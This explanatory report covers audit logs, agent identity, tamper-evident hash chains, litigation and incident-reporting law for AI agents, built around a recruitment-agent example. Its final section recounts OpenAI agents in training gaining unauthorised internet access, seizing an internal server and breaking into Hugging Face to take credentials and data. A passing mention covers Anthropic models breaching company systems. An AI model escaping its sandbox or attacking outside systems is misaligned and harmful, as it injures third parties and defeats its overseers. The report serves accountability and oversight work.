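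Checking an agent's log against a rule can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. Compliance can be determined only if the log preserves every field needed to check the rule for the relevant steps. If even one of those fields is missing, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains.

If a rule bars the agent from rejecting anyone without a recruiter's approval, an auditor needs a record of both the rejection and the approval to check compliance. More log entries won't help if the vendor's software has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definitions. It is still useful to an authority, because it means that officials should use the legal rules to work out which fields they need before they ask for more data. The result applies only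 to the record under examination, and the assessment company may have kept a field that the vendor's log lacks.

As a legal test, the framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as a requirement for prior approval. It does not cover rules that call for judgement, such as one requiring an employer to have a good justification for a criterion that disadvantages women. Nian and colleagues do not say what scores are good enough, and they have not fully audited a working system. They also found that no earlier method met all five conditions, so an authority could not tell vendors to adopt an existing one.

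### The record of one application

The table lists the fields an authority would need in order to examine the recruitment agent's rejection of an applicant at 2:10 on Sunday morning, and the question each field helps answer.

| Field | What the log cannot decide without it |
|---|---|
| Application number on every entry | Which of the weekend's 120,000 actions concerned this applicant |
| Time of each action | Whether the rejection came before or after the assessment agent's replies changed |
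| Assessment agent's full reply and version | Whether the decision drew strongly on the evaluation, which could make the assessment company liable under the GDPR |
| Employer's criteria as they stood that night | Whether the agent departed from the employer's instructions |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and memory | Whether someone had substantially modified the agent since its conformity assessment |
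| Human review, with an explicit entry for "none" | Whether software alone made the decision |
| Text of every message to the applicant | Whether the emails mentioned the use of a high-risk AI system, as Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants |

The application number is the most important field, because without it the other fields may all exist and still be useless to this applicant. This happened to the credit customers Guda and colleagues describe.

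The framework's measures can hide an important gap in a log. If the vendor logged everything in the table except the assessment agent's reply, an authority could still use the log to answer six of the seven questions, a score of 86%, but not the question that is central to this case. An authority should therefore look at which rules a log leaves undecidable and give little weight to the overall percentage.

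The entry for human review needs an explicit "none" because a blank could mean either that no recruiter looked at the application or that the software never recorded reviews. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage does not distinguish these cases, and suggest that software could mark the start and end of each phase. A blank would weaken the applicant's GDPR complaint that software alone made the decision.

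A recruiter's name and the time of a click may not be enough either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events are insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. If a recruiter approved 300 rejections in five minutes, the log would contain 300 approvals. To judge whether these were real reviews, an authority would also need to know what the recruiter saw and for how long.

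Because an agent's behaviour can change between updates, Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping each version of its tool catalogue, along with a record of its memory that investigators can replay. The vendor could then show what the agent had stored from earlier applications when it handled a later one.

### Storage, cost and the six-month minimum

The agent handles 200 applications an hour and produces 12 log entries for each, or 2,400 entries an hour. If it ran continuously for six months, about 4,380 hours, it would produce roughly 10.5 million entries. At an assumed 5 KB each, they would take up about 52 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The entries for the January weekend would take up 0.6 GB.

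Five kilobytes is enough for a tool call and a short reply, but it may not hold everything the wrapper sends to the model, which can include a CV, the job criteria and the results of earlier steps. If the average entry were 200 KB, six months of logs would take up about 2.1 terabytes, which would still fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Logging doesn't have to slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a protected record of it. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. At that rate, it would add about 17 minutes of processing to the agent's 120,000 actions over 50 hours. Members of the same research group built Aegis, so tests by outsiders would be more convincing, but even a delay ten times as long would be tolerable.

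Most of the expense will probably come from designing the log and connecting its entries. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, none of the agent frameworks recorded each decision well enough to explain a refusal of credit, so the company had to build additional software. A small vendor could reasonably complain about this cost, though it would be lower if the vendor planned the log's fields before selling the product.

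Six months is short for complaints about recruitment. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a deadline for complaining to an authority, and national deadlines for discrimination claims vary widely. In France, people have five years after discovering discrimination to claim compensation. If the employer in the recruitment case were French, it and the vendor could delete the logs in July 2028 under the AI Act's minimum, but a rejected applicant could still sue in 2032.

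Applicants may also take months to suspect anything, because each of the 1,800 received one rejection email and could not see the others. An applicant who asks the employer for their personal data may have to wait a month, or three if the request is complex. Someone who asked in June could receive the answer in September, after the vendor had deleted its logs.

An authority can argue that six months is only a minimum and that the "appropriate" period for recruitment should reflect how long applicants have to bring a claim. A company could meet this demand by deleting the full logs after a fixed period and keeping a smaller record for longer, with the application number, time, versions, evaluation, human review and outcome. That record would still show whether rejections rose sharply at a particular hour, though it would not settle every dispute.

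### Privacy and trade secrets

Complete logs of the weekend would contain the work histories and answers of 10,000 people, most of whom will never complain. The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows an organisation to process only the personal data that its purpose requires. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published its guidance on agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, on 18 February 2026 (A&O Shearman, *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective*, 2026). According to the law firm Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the authority wants organisations to limit agents' memory and logs, set retention periods and pseudonymise records, which means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately.

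The more an authority requires companies to log, the more damage a leak can do. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Google that describes logs as a target for attackers, because they may contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls.

Nian and colleagues respond that privacy should affect what is recorded and how, but does not justify keeping no record. They suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting records, and storing short codes calculated from documents instead of the documents. They concede they have not established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

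Careful design would avoid much of the conflict for the recruitment agent. None of the fields in the table requires the applicant's name, photograph or home address. The vendor can store one copy of the CV and refer to it by number instead of repeating the text in several entries. The employer can keep the key that connects application numbers to names, and use it only when someone complains or an authority asks.

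Discrimination claims are harder to investigate. To find out whether the changed evaluations rejected women more often than men, an investigator needs to know the applicants' sex. Checking for discrimination by disability or ethnic origin requires data that the GDPR specially protects. Leaving this information out of the log is better for privacy, but the log then cannot show whether the agent disadvantaged one group.

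The European Union's amending regulation partly addresses this problem. Providers of high-risk systems could already process specially protected data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, and the regulation extends that permission to deployers. The processing must be strictly necessary, so an employer could not use the permission to justify adding disability or ethnic origin to every log entry. It could more easily justify a separate study with restricted access.

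Vendors may object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as their instructions to the model or their ranking method. But storing a log does not publish it, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they obtain. The fields in the table include the assessment agent's reply and version, but not the formula behind the evaluation.

Trade secrecy causes more trouble between the companies themselves. A vendor may refuse to give the employer complete logs, leaving it unable to check decisions it must answer for. The employer should settle its access to the logs before it buys the agent, because it will have little bargaining power once applicants have complained and the vendor has its own liability to consider.

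### Whether to keep the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they request a tool or give an answer. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers log this reasoning, including how the agent divided its goal into tasks, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. In the guidance they cite, however, Google asks for intermediate reasoning only "where feasible".

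Suppose the model wrote, just before the two o'clock rejection, that the applicant's evaluation was below the required 60 points. The log would prove that the model wrote this before the rejection, so it can't be an excuse invented after a complaint. But the model's explanation may still be false, so the log would not prove that the evaluation caused the rejection.

An investigator can compare that text with the rest of the record. If the assessment agent had returned 54 points and the employer's criteria set a minimum of 60, the written reason would fit the other evidence. If the criteria set no minimum, the investigator would have found a fault that the tool calls alone might not reveal. Written reasoning is therefore most useful as a lead and cannot replace the fields in the table.

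The law may also require the stated reason to be accurate, not just plausible. Guda and colleagues point out that when an American lender refuses credit, its stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people significantly affected by a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. An employer that copied the model's reasoning into its reply to an applicant could unknowingly give a false explanation.

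Written reasoning also creates a privacy problem. A model might infer an illness or a pregnancy from a two-year gap in an applicant's CV, and the log would then contain sensitive information that the applicant never supplied. Deleting the inference at once would protect the applicant's privacy but could destroy the best evidence of discrimination. A better solution is to store the reasoning apart from the main log, let fewer people read it, and delete it as soon as the retention period ends, unless someone has complained.

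## Linking records across organisations and protecting them from alteration

An authority could obtain a complete log from every company in the recruitment case and still be unable to follow one application from the job board to the rejection email, because each company designs its log for its own purposes. The logs form an audit trail only if an outsider can match their entries and check that nobody has changed them.

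### Five logs that do not match

Five companies handled the application that the agent rejected at 2:10 on Sunday morning. Each might label it differently.

| Company | What its log contains | Label for the application |
|---|---|---|
| Job board | Delivery of the application | Applicant's account number |
| Vendor | The agent's tool calls and decision | Application number |
| Laboratory | Text entering and leaving the model | A number for each model request |
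| Assessment company | The applicant's answers and the evaluation | Evaluation number |
| Employer | The database entry and the email | Candidate number |

If no company recorded another company's number, an investigator would have to match entries by their content and time. Names would help, but a vendor that follows the advice of data protection authorities keeps names out of its log.

Matching records by time works only if the organisations' clocks are synchronised. The agent handles one application every 18 seconds. If the assessment company's clock ran 40 seconds behind the vendor's, an investigator could attach an evaluation to an application two places away in the queue, and might then wrongly conclude that the agent had rejected people with good scores.

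Shared passwords cause a different error. A recruiter may let the agent use the recruiter's own account in the staff database. The employer's log then records the recruiter as the author of 1,800 rejections that the agent made. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future* that people now commonly give agents their own credentials, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. API keys, which work like passwords for programs, do not prove identity either, because anyone with a copy can use one. If the vendor used a single key for all its customers, the laboratory could not tell from the key which employer's agent had sent a request.

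The number of such accounts adds to the problem. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. This figure includes API keys and ordinary automated accounts as well as AI agents, so it reflects how much companies have to track, not how many agents they run.

Even with separate accounts, records can fail to show the full delegation chain. The assessment company knows that the vendor's agent asked for an evaluation, but it may not know that an employer ordered the task or what the employer allowed. Kurtz and Krawiecka observe that agents pass instructions and credentials to one another through chains that companies rarely verify cryptographically.

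### Identifiers, delegation tokens and trace numbers

Engineers can close these gaps by giving each agent its own identity, attaching proof of its authority to its requests, and numbering the task.

An agent identifier names one agent and links it to its operator. NIST recommends that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions. Inside a company, existing standards can provide much of this. SPIFFE gives a running program a proof of identity that other programs can check, and OAuth 2.0 lets people grant a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Agents from different companies can communicate through A2A, a protocol that Google published in April 2025. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its abilities and the authentication it requires from other agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka find that delegation through A2A still lacks a verifiable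 record of who is accountable.

Proof of authority depends on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed using these signatures to delegate authority to AI agents. Their design has one token, or small signed file, for the user's identity and another for the agent's. A third, the delegation token, connects the two and specifies what the agent may do and until when.

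A trace number identifies the whole task. Programmers already use such numbers to find faults in software that runs on many servers, and the World Wide Web Consortium has a standard for them called Trace Context. Every request carries the trace number and a second number for the step that sent it. An investigator can therefore put the steps in order even when the companies' clocks are not synchronised.

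In the recruitment case, the three could work together as follows:

1. A recruiter signs a delegation token that lets the agent read applications and reject those scoring below 60 points, until eight on Sunday evening.
2. The vendor's software fetches an application, gives it a trace number and includes that number in every later request.
3. The agent consults the assessment agent and passes on a narrower token, which permits an evaluation of these answers but no contact with the applicant.
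4. The assessment agent checks the signatures. Its log then stores the trace number, the token and the identifier of the agent that asked.
5. The recruitment agent presents its own identifier and token to the employer's database, which checks them before it accepts the rejection.
6. An investigator searches all five logs for the trace number and follows the tokens back to the recruiter.

The third step is the least settled. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification intended to carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and to narrow them at each handover. Trace numbers also depend on cooperation, because a company can discard the number it receives and start a new one. Anyone can copy a number into a false record, so the number helps an investigator find entries but does not prove that they are genuine.

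Delegation tokens have a limit too. Nian and colleagues note that the design by South and colleagues covers only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent does afterwards. The recruiter's token would have been valid all weekend and would not have revealed that the evaluations had changed. It would still settle whether the employer had allowed the agent to reject people without a recruiter's approval, which is important for liability.

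### NIST's work on agent standards

Companies do not yet have a common standard for combining these methods for agents. NIST began an initiative in February 2026 to help produce one. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes work on industry-led standards and open protocols, and research into how agents prove their identity. NIST plans to publish voluntary guidelines, which would be binding only if a law or contract referred to them.

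The part most relevant to audit trails is a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It consists largely of questions, including which information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would make it possible to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the permission.

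Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November 2026, nine months after the paper's release, the centre had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but it had not built a demonstration. It was still inviting comments and had yet to produce a draft project description, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence").

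Progress is likely to be faster inside companies than on the open web, because a company controls its own agents and can refuse to run one without an identifier. A shop has no such control over a stranger's agent, and NIST acknowledges that the shop may struggle to tell the agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passwordless sign-in methods, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

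### How a hash chain reveals a change

Even after an investigator has matched the records, someone may dispute whether they are original. Nian and colleagues include the integrity of the evidence among their five conditions for an audit, and they divide protection against alteration into four levels.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of checking | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
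| 1: append-only | The system prevents people from deleting or reordering entries | No code ties an entry to its original content |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a code calculated from the one before | Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every code |
| 3: signed | Entries, or batches of them, also carry a digital signature | Whoever holds the secret key can sign a false version |

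A hash is a short code that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hashing method, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same hash.

Suppose the assessment agent gave an applicant 74 points, above the minimum of 60, but a fault in the vendor's software caused it to reject the applicant. The vendor's log might contain these three records, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters.

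| Record | Content | Previous record's hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:10:01, assessment agent returns 74 points | None | A91F |
| 2 | 2:10:03, recruitment agent rejects application | A91F | 3C07 |
| 3 | 2:10:05, recruitment agent emails applicant | 3C07 | E582 |

The software calculates each record's hash from its content and the previous record's hash. If an employee later changes 74 to 54 to hide the fault, the hash of record 1 becomes, say, 77B0. Record 2 still contains A91F, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch. The employee could put 77B0 into record 2, but that would change record 2's hash and break its link with record 3.

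An employee who can rewrite all three records can use a computer to repair every link almost instantly. Signatures prevent this unless the employee has the secret key. They give less protection against the vendor itself, which could rewrite the log and sign it again with its own key.

The vendor can remove this doubt by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the company. If the employer received E582 at 2:11, the vendor could not later substitute a chain with a different ending. Sending one hash an hour would mean 50 short codes over the weekend and would reveal nothing about the applicants. An authority should therefore ask whether the vendor signs its logs, who holds the signing key, and who received the hashes.

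Such protection is still rare. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any form of tamper-evident record, in which later changes can be detected.

### Tests of a runtime recorder

The program Aegis shows that engineers can build the highest level of protection into a working agent. It hash-chains and signs a record of each tool call the agent makes. Before a call runs, Aegis also checks it against a set of rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

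In the tests, Aegis added at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. It blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected, including attempts to steal data and to make an agent use tools without permission. It raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

Blocking all 48 attacks is limited evidence of security, because the developers chose the attacks. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, a system that misses about 6% of attacks in general could still have blocked all 48. The false alarms could matter more to an employer. At the same rate, the recruitment agent's 120,000 actions would produce 1,440 false alarms over the weekend, when no recruiter is at work to deal with the actions on hold.

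Aegis also does not solve the problem of the five logs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it records which program made the call and in which session, but not the full delegation chain behind the call.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature shows that a record has not changed since someone signed it with a particular key, but not that the record is complete. If the vendor's software never logged failed attempts, the entries it did log would still form an unbroken chain. Someone could also delete the last hour of a log, and the rest would pass every check unless an outsider held a hash from the deleted hour.

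A signature also does not show that the content was true when the software wrote it. Signing a record with the wrong time, or a false transcript such as those in the Hugging Face case, only preserves the false information.

Comparing records from companies with different interests gives better evidence of omissions and alterations. When the assessment agent returns an evaluation, the assessment company and the vendor could each log a hash of the message. If the vendor's log has no entry for an evaluation that the assessment company sent, the investigator has found an omission. If both logs have the same hash, neither company can easily claim later that the score was different. The companies could still agree to lie, or both accurately record an unfair evaluation.

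### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators have already tried to join the records of thousands of companies. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had to assemble data from many exchanges and firms, and published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later.

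Even then the account was incomplete. The 2010 report identified a large automated sale of futures contracts as an important cause. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 with manipulating the same market that day.

The SEC responded to the crash with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The agency adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and must normally report each day's events by eight the next morning.

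Each broker uses its own number for an order, but when one broker sends an order to another, both report the same routing number. The database joins these pairs of reports into a chain and can flag a report that has no match. The recruitment companies could use the same method if they cannot agree on a single trace number.

The clock rules require brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of NIST's official time and exchanges within 100 microseconds, but allow one second for orders that people handle manually. Ordinary internet time services can usually keep a clock accurate to within 50 milliseconds, and an error of that size would be harmless in the recruitment case, where the agent acts once every 1.5 seconds on average.

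The database's budget for 2025 was nearly $250 million, and the industry has fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement, finding that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. To save money, the SEC has loosened some requirements for processing options data.

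Privacy has been just as contentious. Opponents sued in 2024, arguing that collecting every investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing was an unconstitutional search. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting customers' names, addresses and birth years to the database. Regulators can still follow a customer's trades through a coded identifier, but they must ask the broker who the customer is.

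Copying the whole system for AI agents would be a mistake. Brokers are licensed and report a limited set of events, such as placing, changing and cancelling an order, whereas an agent may do almost anything that software allows. A central database of agents' actions would also contain far more private material than a list of trades. The clock limits and the matching reports from both sides are easier to copy and don't require a central database. Authorities should also consider what a database leaves out, because this one does not cover futures and so would still not contain the sale that the 2010 report identified.

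### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

All these methods depend on the other company knowing that it is dealing with an agent. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, is the main American test of whether an agent has to identify itself to the websites it uses.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. In October 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and demanded that Perplexity identify its agents openly. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued the following week, alleging that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon customers' accounts, but the appeals court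 suspended that order while it considered the case.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order. Rijo (2026) explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, penalises whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that this must be a person and that the assistant is a tool, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

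Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends pictures of the open page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and the browser then contacts Amazon. The Ninth Circuit decided that receiving pictures and sending instructions did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The recruitment agent, by contrast, runs on the vendor's servers and collects applications directly from the job board, so a court could accept the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and still find that the vendor had accessed the job board's computers.

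Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The ruling does not give agents a right to remain anonymous. Retail Insight Network notes that the judges limited it to the facts before them and set no general principles about agents or liability under other laws. They sent the case back to the district court, and Amazon can still set conditions for its site by contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

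Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Amazon showed users a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted, so Amazon is now relying on its contract with them. Contracts are a poor basis for an audit trail, because each website can demand different information or none.

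### The case against compulsory identification

A law could require every agent to identify itself, which would help websites keep better logs and warn an agent's operator when something went wrong. The same rule would also help websites shut out competitors. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". It can only refuse agents it recognises. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon was trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertising.

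The judges shared some of this concern. They wrote that banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Civil liberties groups also supported Perplexity in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the EFF's brief.

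Amazon can reasonably reply that a website is responsible for its customers' accounts and may need to limit software that acts far faster than a person. But this is a better argument for rules about security and speed than for a power to refuse every rival's agent. A registration scheme could also shut out smaller companies if only large ones could afford to join, and criminals would not register.

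Privacy is a separate objection. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a job board could combine their records of one person's activity. The agent would be easier to track than many human visitors, who can delete cookies or switch browsers.

An agent could instead present a different identifier to each website. OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in, already allows this for people. The company that issues the identifiers would keep the key that connects them and disclose it only in response to a lawful demand. The job board could then log "agent 5521" without learning whose agent it was, while an authority investigating the rejections could find out. The issuer would hold sensitive information, so the law would have to limit how long it kept the key and who could demand it.

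Lawmakers could also require agents to be traceable without making them disclose their maker to every website. An authority needs to find the responsible organisation after an incident, but a shop usually does not need to know whose agent is buying a pair of shoes. Some websites have good reason to treat software differently, as a bank might before a large transfer. For them, a signed statement that the visitor is an agent acting with its user's permission would often be enough.

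## Finding out that something went wrong

An authority can ask for an agent's records only once it suspects a problem. In the recruitment case, there would be little reason for suspicion because the agent ran without technical errors. The authority may learn what happened that weekend if the law requires a company to report it. Otherwise, it depends on victims, employees, journalists or a company that reports it voluntarily.

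### Victims, whistleblowers and the press

Victims can complain to a market surveillance authority, and under the amended EU AI Act the AI Office may use its powers after a complaint, before it opens a formal investigation. But a rejected job applicant has little evidence of a fault, because a rejection looks the same whether the agent was faulty or another candidate was better. A trade union or equality body that collected fifty complaints would be more likely to notice that the rejections all dated from the same weekend.

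Employees often know more than victims. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run a confidential online channel for them since November 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks. These protections help only employees who realise the law may be involved. An engineer at the vendor who saw rejections jump that weekend might only file a bug report.

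Authorities can learn about an incident from news coverage even if no company has contacted them. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on press articles. It is dated 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic announced the incidents. Such a monitor helps officials spot a case quickly, but an entry contains no more evidence than the article it is based on.

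### Who must report, and how quickly

Several laws require companies to report problems without being asked. In the AI Act, Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems and Article 55 to laboratories whose models have systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for reports under Article 55. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, covers developers of the most powerful models. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity law for organisations such as hospitals, power companies and cloud providers, and DORA is its counterpart for financial firms.

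| Rules | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where it occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
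| Code of practice under Article 55 | The same, by type of harm | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
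| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | From 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Since 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at an organisation it covers | National cybersecurity response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72; final report a month later | Since 18 October 2024, through national laws |
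| DORA | Major computer incident at a financial firm | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 after becoming aware; further reports follow | Since 17 January 2025 |

Article 73 has little practical effect yet, because a recruitment vendor has nothing to report under it until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

The European Commission wants to relax some of the older duties. In November 2025 it proposed to extend the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours, require reports only of breaches that pose a high risk, and create one portal for reports under several laws. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, noted in 2026 that the changes to the GDPR and NIS2 were still under negotiation.

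### Whether the recruitment weekend counts as serious

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A lost chance of a job could count only as a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

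The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets that category narrowly, limiting reports to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. One example it gives is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on the draft and a reporting form that November.

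The vendor's duty to report could therefore depend on the applicants' sex, which its logs may not contain. The vendor would have to report if the agent rejected mostly women, but if it rejected good candidates at random, the vendor could say that the weekend's malfunction had no serious consequences. An authority could reply that data protection is also a fundamental right, and that 1,800 unlawful automated decisions breach it on a large scale.

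The deadline is also uncertain. It falls from 15 days to two if the incident is a "widespread infringement", for example one that harms people's collective interests in at least two EU countries other than those of the vendor and the employer. An incident that harmed applicants from two more countries might meet that test. But the draft guidance gives public health, environmental protection and democratic institutions as examples of collective interests, and job applications don't obviously belong with them.

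The vendor would report to the authority in the employer's country, where the incident occurred. If the laboratory had supplied both the model and the agent, it would report to the AI Office instead. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the country where the laboratory or its legal representative is based. The amended Act does not expressly require the AI Office to inform the authority in the employer's country, although the rejected applicants are most likely to complain there.

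### When the clock starts

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It must report in any event within 15 days after "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident". The 15 days might therefore start when the deployer learns of the incident, even if the provider has not yet heard about it.

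Suppose recruiters notice the unusual number of rejections on Monday and tell the vendor on Wednesday. The assessment company takes another three weeks to confirm that its agent's replies changed. The vendor could argue that it became aware of a serious incident only then, because the Act's definition requires an AI system to have led to the harm.

The opposite reading is more convincing, because a final limit that began only after the company had proved the cause would add nothing to the duty to report immediately at that point. The Act also allows an incomplete first report, which would be unnecessary if companies could wait for certainty. Under the draft guidance, a provider that does not yet know whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible should likewise send an initial report. The vendor should therefore count from Wednesday at the latest, and from Monday to be safe.

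This works only if the company knows that its own system malfunctioned. A company that reads about a break-in elsewhere and has no reason to connect it with its agents is not aware of a serious incident under either interpretation. The code of practice for models is clearer on this point, because its deadlines run from the day the laboratory learns that its model was involved.

Data protection law requires the organisation responsible for the data to report a breach, whatever caused it. European data protection authorities consider the organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that the data has been compromised, even if it does not know whether the intruder was a person or an agent.

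Early reporting has another advantage for investigators. The vendor will want to repair its agent on Monday, but Article 73 requires it to inform the authority before making any change during its investigation that could affect later findings about the causes. Under the Commission's draft, such changes include software updates and changes to log files.

### The Hugging Face breach

The dates in OpenAI's technical report on the breach of Hugging Face show that the company had evidence of its agents' behaviour for almost eight weeks before it connected them with the breach. Agents in training had gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May 2026, and an internal team noticed at about that time.

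On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to agents taking part in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal server, and the company took the server offline that day. OpenAI later attributed the takeover to its agents. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

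Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained passwords and keys, took a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own customers' data.

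Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data were safe. On 19 July OpenAI received a new alert about agents in its internal systems, and at first saw no connection to Hugging Face. Its staff found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI published its involvement on 21 July.

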